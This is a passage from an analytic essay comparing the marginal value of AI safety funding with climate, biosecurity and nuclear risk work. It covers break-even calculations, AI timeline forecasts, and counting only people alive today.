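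Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reply that researchers already focus too much on implausible extremes. They found that the two highest-emission scenarios make up about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. Kemp and colleagues had projected that two billion people could live in places that average above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. Burgess and colleagues object that the scenario behind this projection assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy. They consider warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C a more plausible high-end range, with damage of roughly 2 to 15 per cent of world output in 2100.

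Kemp, Xu and colleagues rightly argue in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenarios is a poor measure of how well researchers have studied catastrophe. A study of maize yields at 5°C of warming does not show whether governments and trade would survive. But Burgess and colleagues are right that some alarming projections assume emissions that now look unlikely.

*Climate Endgame* gives no probability of existential catastrophe, so it can't supply a value for the equation, but it can justify giving some weight to an estimate much higher than Ord's. If someone gives a 10 per cent weight to a risk of 5 per cent per century and the rest to Ord's figure, their average estimate is 0.59 per cent, and the break-even ratio falls from 1,100 to about 190.

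Evidence about tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change becomes self-sustaining or irreversible, has become more worrying for low levels of warming. Qazinform's *World 'very likely' to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade* reports that the world is already too warm for most tropical coral reefs, and that ice sheets and the Amazon could suffer lasting changes below 2°C. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which the West Antarctic ice sheet begins an irreversible collapse at about 2°C. Halstead says such a collapse could raise the sea by about five metres over a century. That would be a disaster for coastal cities, but people would have decades to move, so the collapse would add much more to the harm people suffer from climate change than to existential risk.

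### Does all the climate money count?

Climate finance totals overstate effective spending. Abraham and colleagues count the full cost of an investment, including $111 billion that households spent on battery electric cars in 2024. Many of those buyers would otherwise have bought a petrol car, so much of the money paid for transport they needed anyway. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance* also questions the scope and method behind the $2 trillion headline figure.

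A stricter count still leaves a huge gap:

| What counts as climate spending | Yearly amount | Tractability needed, relative to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| All mitigation finance | $1,907 billion | 700,000 times |
| A tenth of mitigation finance | $191 billion | 71,000 times |
| Grants for all climate purposes | $134 billion | 50,000 times |
| Philanthropy, on Halstead's figure | $10 billion | 3,700 times |

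The last row is too generous to climate work, because a solar farm cuts emissions whether a charity or a profit-seeking company builds it.

Returns on clean technology spending may not diminish in the usual way. Abraham and colleagues report that the cost of solar electricity fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, partly because early policy support and investment built the industry. A dollar for a new technology could therefore do more good than its share of total spending suggests. But once a technology is cheap, private investors will pay for it, and a donor's money adds less.

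### When the harm comes

Spreading Ord's figure evenly over the century exaggerates the risk in the next ten years, because much of the warming is still to come. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C. On current policies, warming would reach 2.8°C this century and continue afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025*. If only 1 per cent of the century's existential risk falls in the first ten years, rather than 10 per cent, the break-even ratio rises from 1,100 to 11,000.

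Emission cuts also take a long time to make a difference. Mail & Guardian reports that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Even stopping these emissions entirely for the ten years before the transition would lower the peak by only about 0.2°C, and most of the benefit would come after the transition.

Aligned AI might make it much cheaper to remove carbon from the air. Returning to 1.5°C would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, and nobody yet knows whether that is feasible. AI could not quickly restore a lost ice sheet, so early emissions cuts would keep some of their benefit even if the AI transition went well.

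### A serious problem with a low marginal return

Climate change can be a major problem, and the world can be spending too little on it, even if mitigation rarely breaks even with AI safety work. Kemp and colleagues cite an IPCC finding that half to three quarters of humanity could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. Abraham and colleagues estimate that mitigation needs $7.8 trillion a year until 2030, about four times what it received in 2024.

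Halstead helped to set up a climate fund and wants governments and companies to spend more on climate change, but he thinks the next dollar does more good against engineered viruses, AI or nuclear war because those risks are so neglected. A donor who mainly wants to protect poor farmers from drought can fund climate work without disputing the break-even calculation.

### Climate change as a cause of other disasters

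Climate change could cause an existential catastrophe indirectly, by making wars or pandemics more likely. Kemp and colleagues also warn of a latent risk, a danger that matters only after something else has gone wrong. For example, people might cope with a hotter climate in normal times, but it could prevent them from recovering after a nuclear war.

Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get an estimate above 1 in 1,000. He doubts that warming could be an important cause of war between the United States and Russia or China, though it could contribute more to conflicts between India and its neighbours. A commenter on the *climate change problem profile* quotes its guess of at most about 1 in 1,000 and asks for the reasoning behind that figure.

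Adding 1 in 1,000 per century to Ord's estimate doubles the risk and halves the break-even ratio, to about 560. Adding 1 in 100, ten times what either source suggests, cuts the ratio to about 100. The latent risk can matter as much. Sandberg's estimates imply an existential risk from nuclear war of 0.35 per cent over ten years. If a hotter climate made the lasting damage from a war a tenth worse, it would add 0.035 percentage points to that risk, more than three times the direct risk from climate change.

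Emission cuts will hardly change the temperature before 2036, so they can't do much before then to prevent a war or help its survivors. Work on relations between nuclear powers can have an effect sooner, and Halstead considers it a better way to prevent such wars.

### Neglected climate work

Some parts of climate mitigation receive far less money than others. Abraham and colleagues report that nearly 95 per cent of mitigation finance goes to energy, transport and buildings. In 2024, industry received $29 billion of climate finance and waste received $10 billion. Even the amount for waste is more than three times the weighted total for AI safety. On Ord's figures, a climate niche whose work could affect the whole climate risk has a break-even limit of about $2.7 million a year, the same as nuclear work. If it could affect only a fifth of that risk, the limit falls to about $0.5 million.

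Research on extreme warming might be a small enough expense to break even. Kemp and colleagues note that none of the IPCC's 14 special reports covers catastrophic climate change, and they propose one. In a reply to a letter, Kemp, Xu and colleagues concede that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus weakens its conclusions, but they value its legitimacy. A $1 million campaign for such a report would break even if it removed about 4 per cent of the climate risk over the next ten years, or 0.4 per cent of the risk over the century. The 4 per cent reduction is implausible, but the 0.4 per cent reduction is possible if the report changed how governments prepare.

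Policy advocacy can direct much more money than it costs. Abraham and colleagues credit the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law, with mobilising $370 billion for clean energy. If that money does as much good per dollar as average mitigation spending, a campaign would have to win a law of that size for about $520,000 to match AI safety. Such gains can be temporary, as the Trump administration's rollback of clean energy policies shows.

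Research on reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere is unusual because the method could cool the planet quickly. But Kemp and colleagues warn that temperatures would rise abruptly if a war or another disaster interrupted its use. More research could therefore reduce existential risk or increase it, depending on whether it leads to safer decisions or to careless use.

### If the transition is a long way off

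Long timelines strengthen the case for climate work more than for most other causes, because climate risk grows over time. If the transition is a century away, all of Ord's 0.1 per cent counts and the break-even ratio falls to about 110. Climate risk that continues after an early transition has the same effect, as long as today's work still reduces that risk.

In every row of the table, p is 10 per cent and AI safety spending is $3 billion. The last column gives the largest yearly budget at which climate work would break even if it were as tractable as AI safety work.

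| Assumption | Break-even ρ | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate, spread evenly, ten years | 1,100 | $2.7 million |
| Only 1% of the century's risk falls in those ten years | 11,000 | $0.27 million |
| Halstead's direct and indirect risks, all before the transition | 5,600 | $0.5 million |
| Ord's estimate plus an indirect risk of 1 in 1,000 | 560 | $5.4 million |
| Ord's estimate plus an indirect risk of 1 in 100 | 100 | $30 million |
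| Ord's estimate, whole century | 110 | $27 million |
| Whole century plus an indirect risk of 1 in 100 | 10 | $300 million |

Even in the last row, mitigation as a whole falls short of break-even by a factor of more than 6,000, but a well-chosen niche could do much better. If research on extreme warming received $5 million a year and could affect a fifth of the risk, it would be about 12 times as good as AI safety under those assumptions. A campaign that won a law on the scale of the Inflation Reduction Act would break even at a cost of about $58 million. These results require both a distant transition and an indirect risk far above the published guesses. Someone who accepts only one of these assumptions would need to find an unusually cheap project.

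## Do short timelines favour AI safety work or count against it?

Short timelines favour AI safety work that pays off quickly. If the AI transition is near, there are only a few years in which a pandemic or nuclear war could happen first, so work on other risks has less to prevent. But a near transition also leaves less time for safety research to mature. For recruiting a new safety researcher, the two effects roughly cancel. For slower projects, such as starting a training programme, a short timeline is a reason to prefer biosecurity.

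### The scaling condition

The pre-transition risk, hT, is proportional to T, the time until the transition. If the transition comes in five years instead of ten, the break-even odds, p/(1 − p), halve. This assumes that a dollar of safety work removes the same share of AI risk in both cases.

Suppose instead that the tractability of AI safety grows as T<sup>α</sup> and the tractability of the other cause as T<sup>β</sup>. An exponent of 0 means the date makes no difference, and an exponent of 1 means that halving the time halves the share of the risk that a dollar removes. The reduction ratio then grows as T<sup>β − α</sup>, and multiplying by the T in hT gives:

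break-even odds ∝ T<sup>1 + β − α</sup>

Shorter timelines favour AI safety only if α is below 1 + β. If α is higher, they favour the other cause.

This example compares three AI safety projects with a stockpile of protective masks. As long as someone keeps replacing the masks, the stockpile cuts the risk by the same percentage every year, so its β is 0.

- Fixing a fault in the system that monitors current models helps at once. If later models keep the fix, α is 0.
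- A recruited researcher works until the transition, so the years of research grow in proportion to T, and α is 1.
- A new programme that trains one researcher a year produces about 4.5 years of research by year three, 50 by year ten and 450 by year 30. The total grows with the square of T, so α is 2.

The table's ten-year case is the middle cell of the earlier break-even grid. AI safety is the better choice when p is above the value shown.

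| AI safety project | α | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix to current models | 0 | 2.9% | 9.1% | 23% |
| One recruited researcher | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Training programme | 2 | 25% | 9.1% | 3.2% |

The timeline doesn't affect the second row because shortening it reduces both the period in which a pandemic could happen and the researcher's working time by the same proportion.

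α also depends on what a person or organisation can contribute. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) argues that experienced researchers who can start now probably achieve the most if the transition is near. But it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, because new organisations take time to hire and train people. A large foundation therefore has a higher α than an experienced researcher. A short timeline could be a reason for the researcher to stay in AI safety and for the foundation to make its next grant in biosecurity.

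Longer timelines also give governments and other donors more time to notice the danger, and Forethought expects them to put more into AI safety as a result. That would leave fewer good opportunities for each new dollar. This lowers α, so the figures of 1 and 2 above may be too high.

### How the risks themselves change with the date

The calculation so far holds p fixed, but AI may be more dangerous if it arrives early. Forethought expects capabilities to rise faster around the transition on short timelines, which leaves less time to use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones. But early arrival could also reduce the danger, because today's models learn from human text and may be unusually easy to align, while a system built decades from now might work quite differently.

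*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* includes a guess that p falls from 50 per cent by one point a year, which would put the odds of AI catastrophe at 0.89 after three years and 0.25 after 30. The odds fall roughly as T<sup>−0.55</sup> over that range, so short timelines would count against AI safety work only if α exceeded 1.55 + β.

Other risks may also continue after the transition, which weakens the usual argument for AI safety on short timelines. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, another version of Forethought's note, includes guesses by Mia and Will about how much of the future humanity will lose to catastrophes such as war and bioweapons over the next century if AI does not take over.

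| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia's guess | Will's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2035 | 4% | 3% |
| 2045 | 5% | 4.5% |

Counting from the note's publication in January 2026, the last date is about ten times as far away as the first. The loss is only 1.7 times as large by Mia's guesses and three times as large by Will's, so it grows as T<sup>0.22</sup> and T<sup>0.48</sup> respectively. If today's work still reduces these risks after the transition, those exponents replace the 1 in the condition.

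With both corrections, short timelines count against AI safety work once α exceeds about 0.8 + β using Mia's guesses, or 1.0 + β using Will's. This is close to the original condition, but only because two rough guesses happen to offset each other.

### Projects that take years to start working

A power of T poorly describes a project that achieves nothing until it is finished. Suppose a mask stockpile takes one year to set up, a new vaccine platform takes five, and a new safety researcher needs three years of training. The table shows how many years of protection or research each project provides before the transition.

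| Project | Lead time | 4 years to transition | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask stockpile | 1 year | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| Vaccine platform | 5 years | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Experienced researcher on current models | None | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Newly trained researcher | 3 years | 1 | 7 | 27 |

Shortening the timeline from ten years to four leaves the stockpile with a third of its years of protection and the newly trained researcher with a seventh of their years of work, so it favours the stockpile over training the researcher. It leaves the vaccine platform with nothing, so it favours training the researcher over the platform. In both comparisons, the shorter timeline favours the faster project, whichever cause it belongs to.

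In a 2022 discussion, *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, Tristan Cook drew a similar distinction between fast and slow projects in work that helps people in the near term. He thought that people outside AI mostly ignored the issue.

Slow projects can still be worthwhile when there is a fair chance that transformative AI will arrive early. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He says much the same about founding organisations and training students, and guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time.

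One commenter gave a 50 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. If full automation is the real deadline, the book keeps only about half its value. The commenter also argued that work aimed at an early transition usually remains useful if the transition comes late, while work aimed at a late transition is less useful if it comes early. This seems right for research on current models, which also trains the people doing it, but less obviously right for a rushed political campaign that uses up its supporters' goodwill.

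### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts published in 2026 range from about a year to several decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has shortened its timelines considerably in a few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past.

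That forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project had said in August that its dates were based on the fastest technically feasible progress. Readers who expect governments or companies to slow development would need later dates in the equation. The newsletter essay *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

The heads of AI labs also expect AI to match human abilities soon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent.

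Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of three to 100 years. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored, Lee (2026) reports a median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it.

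Estimates of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 AI researchers in which 22 per cent said that AGI already exists and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, but 52 per cent said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The relevant date for the equation is when AI becomes able to determine the long-term future, which could be well after a system is first called AGI.

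The record of recent forecasts gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But predicting progress over 18 months is a different task from predicting when AI will transform the world.

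The next table shows what these dates imply for biosecurity, using the weighted spending ratio of 8.1 and assuming that tractability does not depend on the date. One yearly risk is the average implied by Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, and the other is Cotra's 2 per cent, spread over ten years.

| Date of transition | Years away | Break-even p, Ord's biological risk (0.03% a year) | Break-even p, Cotra's biological risk (0.2% a year) |
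|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 2029 | 3 | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 2038 | 12 | 2.8% | 16% |
| 2050 | 24 | 5.5% | 28% |

Someone who puts p at 10 per cent and accepts Ord's estimate of biological risk should favour AI safety whichever date for the transition is right. If they accept Cotra's estimate instead, they should favour AI safety if the transition is less than about seven years away, and biosecurity if it is further off. That seven-year threshold would change if AI makes pandemics more likely with each passing year.

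### Averaging over a spread of dates

Nobody knows the date, so a funder has to compare the average good that each project does across the possible dates. Finding the break-even p for the median date can give the wrong answer, and so can finding it for each date and averaging the results.

Let ρ<sub>10</sub> be the reduction ratio if the transition is ten years away. If p is the same on every date and hT is small, the break-even condition is:

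p/(1 − p) = 10h × ρ<sub>10</sub> × average of (T/10)<sup>1 + β</sup> ÷ average of (T/10)<sup>α</sup>

Suppose timelines of three, ten and 30 years are equally likely. For the mask stockpile, the average of T/10 is (0.3 + 1 + 3)/3, or 1.43. For the training programme, the average of (T/10)<sup>2</sup> is (0.09 + 1 + 9)/3, or 3.36. The ten-year break-even odds of 0.1 therefore become 0.1 × 1.43/3.36, or 0.043, and the break-even p is 4.1 per cent.

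| AI safety project | Break-even p at the median date | Average of the three break-even values | Break-even p from average benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix to current models | 9.1% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| One recruited researcher | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Training programme | 9.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |

The training programme does 100 times as much good with 30 years to the transition as with three, so the late date accounts for most of its average benefit. Averaging the three break-even values gives the early date the same weight as the others, even though the programme has barely started by then. Someone who puts p at 6 per cent would choose the stockpile if they planned for the median date, but the training programme if they compared average benefits.

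When the stockpile is compared with the fix to current models, uncertainty about the date of the transition favours the stockpile instead. The fix does the same good whenever the transition comes, but the stockpile prevents more harm if it comes late. The effect is stronger with a distribution like Ord's, because a small chance of a transition a century away raises the average wait well above the median of 12 years.

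Funders should also give extra weight to dates on which the future is likely to go better, because survival is worth more in those cases. Mia and Will guess that a future without an AI takeover is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than by 2027. This factor cancels out when funders compare causes on a single date, but across several dates it shifts the average slightly towards projects that do well in the 2035 case.

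### Does AI make other work pointless?

Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined three versions of the much stronger claim that short timelines make work on anything except AI nearly useless, and rejected all three as general rules.

One version of the argument is that aligned AI will soon solve the other problems anyway. The researchers reply that after a solution is invented, someone still has to build it, pay for it and get it past political opposition. They cite an estimate that political failure to deliver HIV treatment will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030, even though excellent drugs already exist. AI also helps both sides of a conflict. A malaria drug has no opponent using AI, but rival states will use AI against each other, so a nuclear treaty is harder to leave to AI. And if aligned AI will solve everything, it could also take over much of today's AI safety research.

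Another version of the argument, that nothing else matters because misaligned AI will kill everyone, is true only in the futures where that happens, and the factor 1 − p already allows for those. A nuclear war could also wipe out the results of most other work, but few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one.

The remaining version of the argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that people should save their resources and wait. Rethink Priorities' researchers point out that this uncertainty also affects AI safety work, and that a field loses its experts when work in it stops. They also doubt that the transition will be a single sudden event. In 1951, Bertrand Russell expected that by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under one government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of these happened, and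 ordinary diplomacy continued to matter.

These replies rebut the claim that other work is pointless, but commenters pointed out that they do not address the main case for AI safety. One agreed that much other work is about as valuable as before, but said this was irrelevant if AI safety is more important. Rethink Priorities' researchers answered that comparing the causes overall was outside their scope, though they doubted that AI work is always more valuable.

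Another commenter proposed a middle position in which AI removes perhaps 50 to 90 per cent of the value of other work. In the ten-year case, the break-even p falls from 9.1 per cent to 4.8 per cent if other work loses half its value, and to 1 per cent if it loses 90 per cent. The researchers resisted any general percentage, because AI can also make a project more valuable. For example, limiting sales of the ingredients for biological weapons matters more once AI has made it easy to learn how to make them.

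Someone who applies this kind of discount because they expect AI to make the stockpile obsolete soon also counts the timeline twice if their equation already uses a short T. When the alternative is a fix to current models, taking 70 per cent off the value of a stockpile has the same effect on the break-even p as moving the transition from ten years away to three. The 40 per cent discount in Rethink Priorities' newer model may overlap with the timeline in this way.

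## Does the ranking hold if only people alive today count?

Some people care little about whether future generations come to exist, and governments answer mainly to living citizens. A present-generation analysis, which counts only benefits to people alive today, greatly strengthens the case for nuclear work and modestly strengthens that for biosecurity. On Ord's estimates and with ten years to the transition, someone who puts p at 10 per cent should still prefer AI safety to biosecurity. Nuclear work roughly ties with AI safety if effective spending on nuclear work is $100 million a year, but is much less valuable if that spending is $2 billion a year.

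### Counting deaths instead of lost potential

According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 per cent. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1 per cent, so such a war would destroy about 2 per cent of humanity's long-term potential on average. But it might kill five billion of the eight billion people alive today. If only those eight billion count, the war would be about 60 per cent as bad as extinction, which makes nuclear risk about 30 times as important as it is when judged by long-term potential.

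Pandemics gain much less, because Ord's estimate for them already covers the worst cases. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and a 2 per cent chance that one would cause extinction. That leaves an 8 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills at least a billion people but not everyone. If each of these smaller pandemics killed an eighth of humanity, including them would raise expected deaths from 2 to 3 per cent of humanity. Biological risk therefore grows by at least half.

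AI risk may count for less if only people alive today count. The AI catastrophe probability, p, includes futures in which people permanently lose control but stay alive, and those futures may be much less bad for present people than death. If a third of AI catastrophes left everyone alive and reasonably well off, p would have to fall by a third in this analysis.

Counting only people alive today also changes which projects are best within a cause. Shulman and Thornley say that refuges to help civilisation recover would mainly benefit the long-term future. A refuge for a thousand people could save humanity, but it would save only a thousand of the people alive today.

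### Lifland's calculation

In 2022, Eli Lifland tested a popular claim that existential risk deserves priority even if future people don't matter. He estimated what it would cost to save the life of one person alive today through each kind of work.

| Cause | Cost of removing 1% of the risk | Lives that would save | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3 billion | 8 million | $375 |
| Biosecurity | about $2.5 billion | 2.4 million | $1,000 |
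| Nuclear war | $25 billion | 20 million | $1,250 |
| Global health charities | – | – | $4,500 |

The AI line uses the older 80,000 Hours estimate, which was already several years old in 2022. Lifland had to guess that spending of $100 million a year would last 30 years. He took the 10 per cent risk from Ord's 2020 book. One per cent of that risk, multiplied by eight billion people, is eight million lives.

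For biosecurity, he started with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 figure of $250 billion and Ord's 3 per cent risk, which together give about $104,000 per life. He thought this was far too pessimistic, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their estimate conservative and the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. He suggested a range of $1,000 to $10,000 instead and used $1,000. That number is based on his judgement of how wrong the original figure was, not on any particular project. At $10,000, biosecurity would have looked worse than global health.

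The nuclear estimate combines a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years with five billion deaths. Lifland picked the 40 per cent from 80,000 Hours' range of 10 to 85 per cent.

He also listed $450 for animal welfare, converted into human lives, and $125 to $1,250 for existential risk work in general. That range came from the 0.01% Fund's target.

Lifland called the estimates rough and treated differences of up to a factor of 10 or even 100 as approximate equality. He concluded that a strong preference for existential risk work may require caring about future people. The table was not meant to rank AI, pandemics and nuclear war precisely.

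### Two errors in the nuclear line

Lifland wrote that he assumed nuclear risk was as tractable as biological risk, but he put the cost of removing 1 per cent of the risk at $25 billion for nuclear and $2.5 billion for biological. If both cost $2.5 billion, nuclear work saves a life for $125 and ranks first, ahead of AI safety. If both cost $25 billion, nuclear work still saves a life for $1,250, while the cost per life saved by biosecurity rises to about $10,400. In both cases, with his other inputs unchanged, nuclear work is about eight times as cost-effective as biosecurity.

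The commenters seem to have missed this. One of them questioned the nuclear line for other reasons, finding the source of the probability ambiguous and the expected deaths too low.

The probability also makes the expected deaths too high, because the 40 per cent covers any nuclear war, while five billion deaths is an estimate for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale war this century at around 3 per cent, close to Ord's 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, spending $2.5 billion to remove 1 per cent of the risk saves 2.5 million lives at $1,000 each. At 3 per cent, saving each life costs about $1,700.

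The two errors almost cancel, so Lifland's $1,250 is reasonable on his own assumptions. Nuclear work and biosecurity then cost the same per life, nearly three times as much as AI safety.

### The same sums with current figures

Lifland's cost estimates predate most of the money now going into AI safety, and he counted a century of biological and nuclear risk. The next table uses current effective spending and counts only the risk in the ten years before an assumed transition. It keeps k at 0.1 for every cause, so removing 1 per cent of a risk means raising spending by about a tenth for ten years. The biological figures include the extra half for smaller pandemics.

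| Cause and estimate | Effective spending per year | Expected deaths in ten years | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, p = 10% | $3 billion | 800 million | $375 |
| AI safety, p = 2% | $3 billion | 160 million | $1,900 |
| Biosecurity, Ord | $370 million | 36 million | $1,000 |
| Biosecurity, Cotra | $370 million | 240 million | $150 |
| Nuclear, 0.05% chance of war a year | $100 million | 25 million | $400 |
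| Nuclear, 0.05% chance of war a year | $2 billion | 25 million | $8,000 |
| Nuclear, 0.5% chance of war a year | $2 billion | 250 million | $800 |

The AI figure matches Lifland's by coincidence. The field is much larger than he assumed, which makes progress more expensive, but the extra spending has to continue for only ten years instead of 30.

The cost of saving a life through global health work has barely changed. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved for the four programmes it recommends, which include bed nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A supplements. The evidence for these figures is far better than the evidence for anything in the table, because bed nets have been tested in many trials, while the values of k for AI, pandemics and nuclear war are guesses. If k were 0.01 for AI safety instead of 0.1, its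 cost per life saved would rise to $3,750 and its advantage over global health would mostly disappear.

A $100 million research programme on producing food without sunlight would match AI safety if it prevented just under 1 per cent of the 27.5 million famine deaths expected over ten years from nuclear war between the United States and Russia. That figure assumes a 0.05 per cent chance of war a year and uses an estimate, cited by Shulman and Thornley, that the famine would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman himself expects a milder nuclear winter and more successful emergency measures, though he and Thornley still expect billions of deaths.

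### What governments would pay

Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on all these risks even if it gives no weight to future generations. They use the cost-benefit method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

Here, a global catastrophe means an event that kills at least five billion people. Ord's estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance of one over the next century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is steady. Over ten years, the average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

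They then propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they assume, cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

- If at least five in nine people die in such a catastrophe, the cut saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
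- Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The measures pass the test even on that last figure. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

The weak point is the size of the cut in risk. They defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of them. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than an estimate built up from the individual measures.

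Their argument also doesn't rank the causes. Their itemised costs total about $320 billion, with $300 billion for pandemics and only $10 billion each for AI and nuclear war. The package can also pass a government's test without being a good donation. A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives worldwide, at up to $80,000 each. Even with the larger cut, each life costs up to $16,000, several times GiveWell's figures. The American government will pay millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, whereas a donor can look for the cheapest way to save a life anywhere.

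A government could fund Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures without believing any forecast about extinction, which gives biosecurity an advantage here that AI safety lacks. They cite an estimate that COVID cost the United States about $16 trillion, which implies that cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year. Their measures cost slightly less than that.

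Ordinary pandemics usually account for fewer expected deaths than the worst pandemics. A 1 per cent yearly chance of another COVID, with seven million recorded deaths, adds 0.7 million expected deaths over ten years, compared with 36 million from the worst pandemics on Ord's estimate. But the superforecasters' extinction estimate implies only about 0.12 million expected deaths from the worst pandemics in that time. Anyone who accepts that estimate should judge biosecurity mainly by its effect on ordinary pandemics, and should then count government biodefence in full.

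### Jones's model of AI spending

Jones asks how much a society of self-interested people should spend to reduce AI risk. His rule of thumb multiplies three numbers:

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = k × risk × value of life

Here k has the same meaning as in the break-even equation, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. An American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying 180 by a k of 0.01 and a 1 per cent risk gives 1.8 per cent, so the society should spend nearly 2 per cent of its income.

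His full model justifies more spending. The baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives in ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which cuts the risk to 0.67 per cent. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the budget to 29.5 per cent.

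Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 per cent, even though AI poses a risk in almost all of them, because spending can be too ineffective to be worthwhile. In the baseline, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of benefit, but if spending were five times less effective, it would buy only 60 cents' worth.

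The best budget is sometimes zero in Jones's model partly because Jones assumes that the first dollar has a limited effect. If k is constant instead, as in the break-even equation, the first dollars in an empty field are extremely valuable, so the best budget is never zero.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that even on Yann LeCun's very low estimate of AI risk, a planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger. This is what complete safety would be worth, but spending that much might not achieve it, so Jones's figures are the better guide to a budget.

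Jones notes that his framework also applies to other existential risks. If k is again 0.01 and each person has a 0.45 per cent chance of dying in a pandemic over ten years, his rule of thumb gives spending of 0.8 per cent of income. For the United States that is more than $200 billion a year, compared with about $3.3 billion in the three biodefence budgets counted earlier.

### People alive today will age

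A commenter on Lifland's post pointed out that his figures overstate the benefit to people alive today, because over a century almost all of them will die of other causes, and the survivors will have fewer years left to live.

Suppose everyone alive today has exactly 40 years left. Each of them would lose 40 years in an extinction now, ten in an extinction 30 years from now, and none in an extinction after 2066. If the risk is the same every year for a century, the average loss is eight years, a fifth of the loss from an extinction today. The true share is somewhat higher because many of today's children will live well beyond 2066.

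Ageing matters a great deal in a calculation that runs to 2100 or later. Lifland's $1,000 for biosecurity becomes about $5,000 for every 40 years of life saved. His $375 for AI safety becomes only $500 by the same measure if the AI catastrophe would come in ten years. Ageing therefore widens AI safety's lead from a factor of under three to ten.

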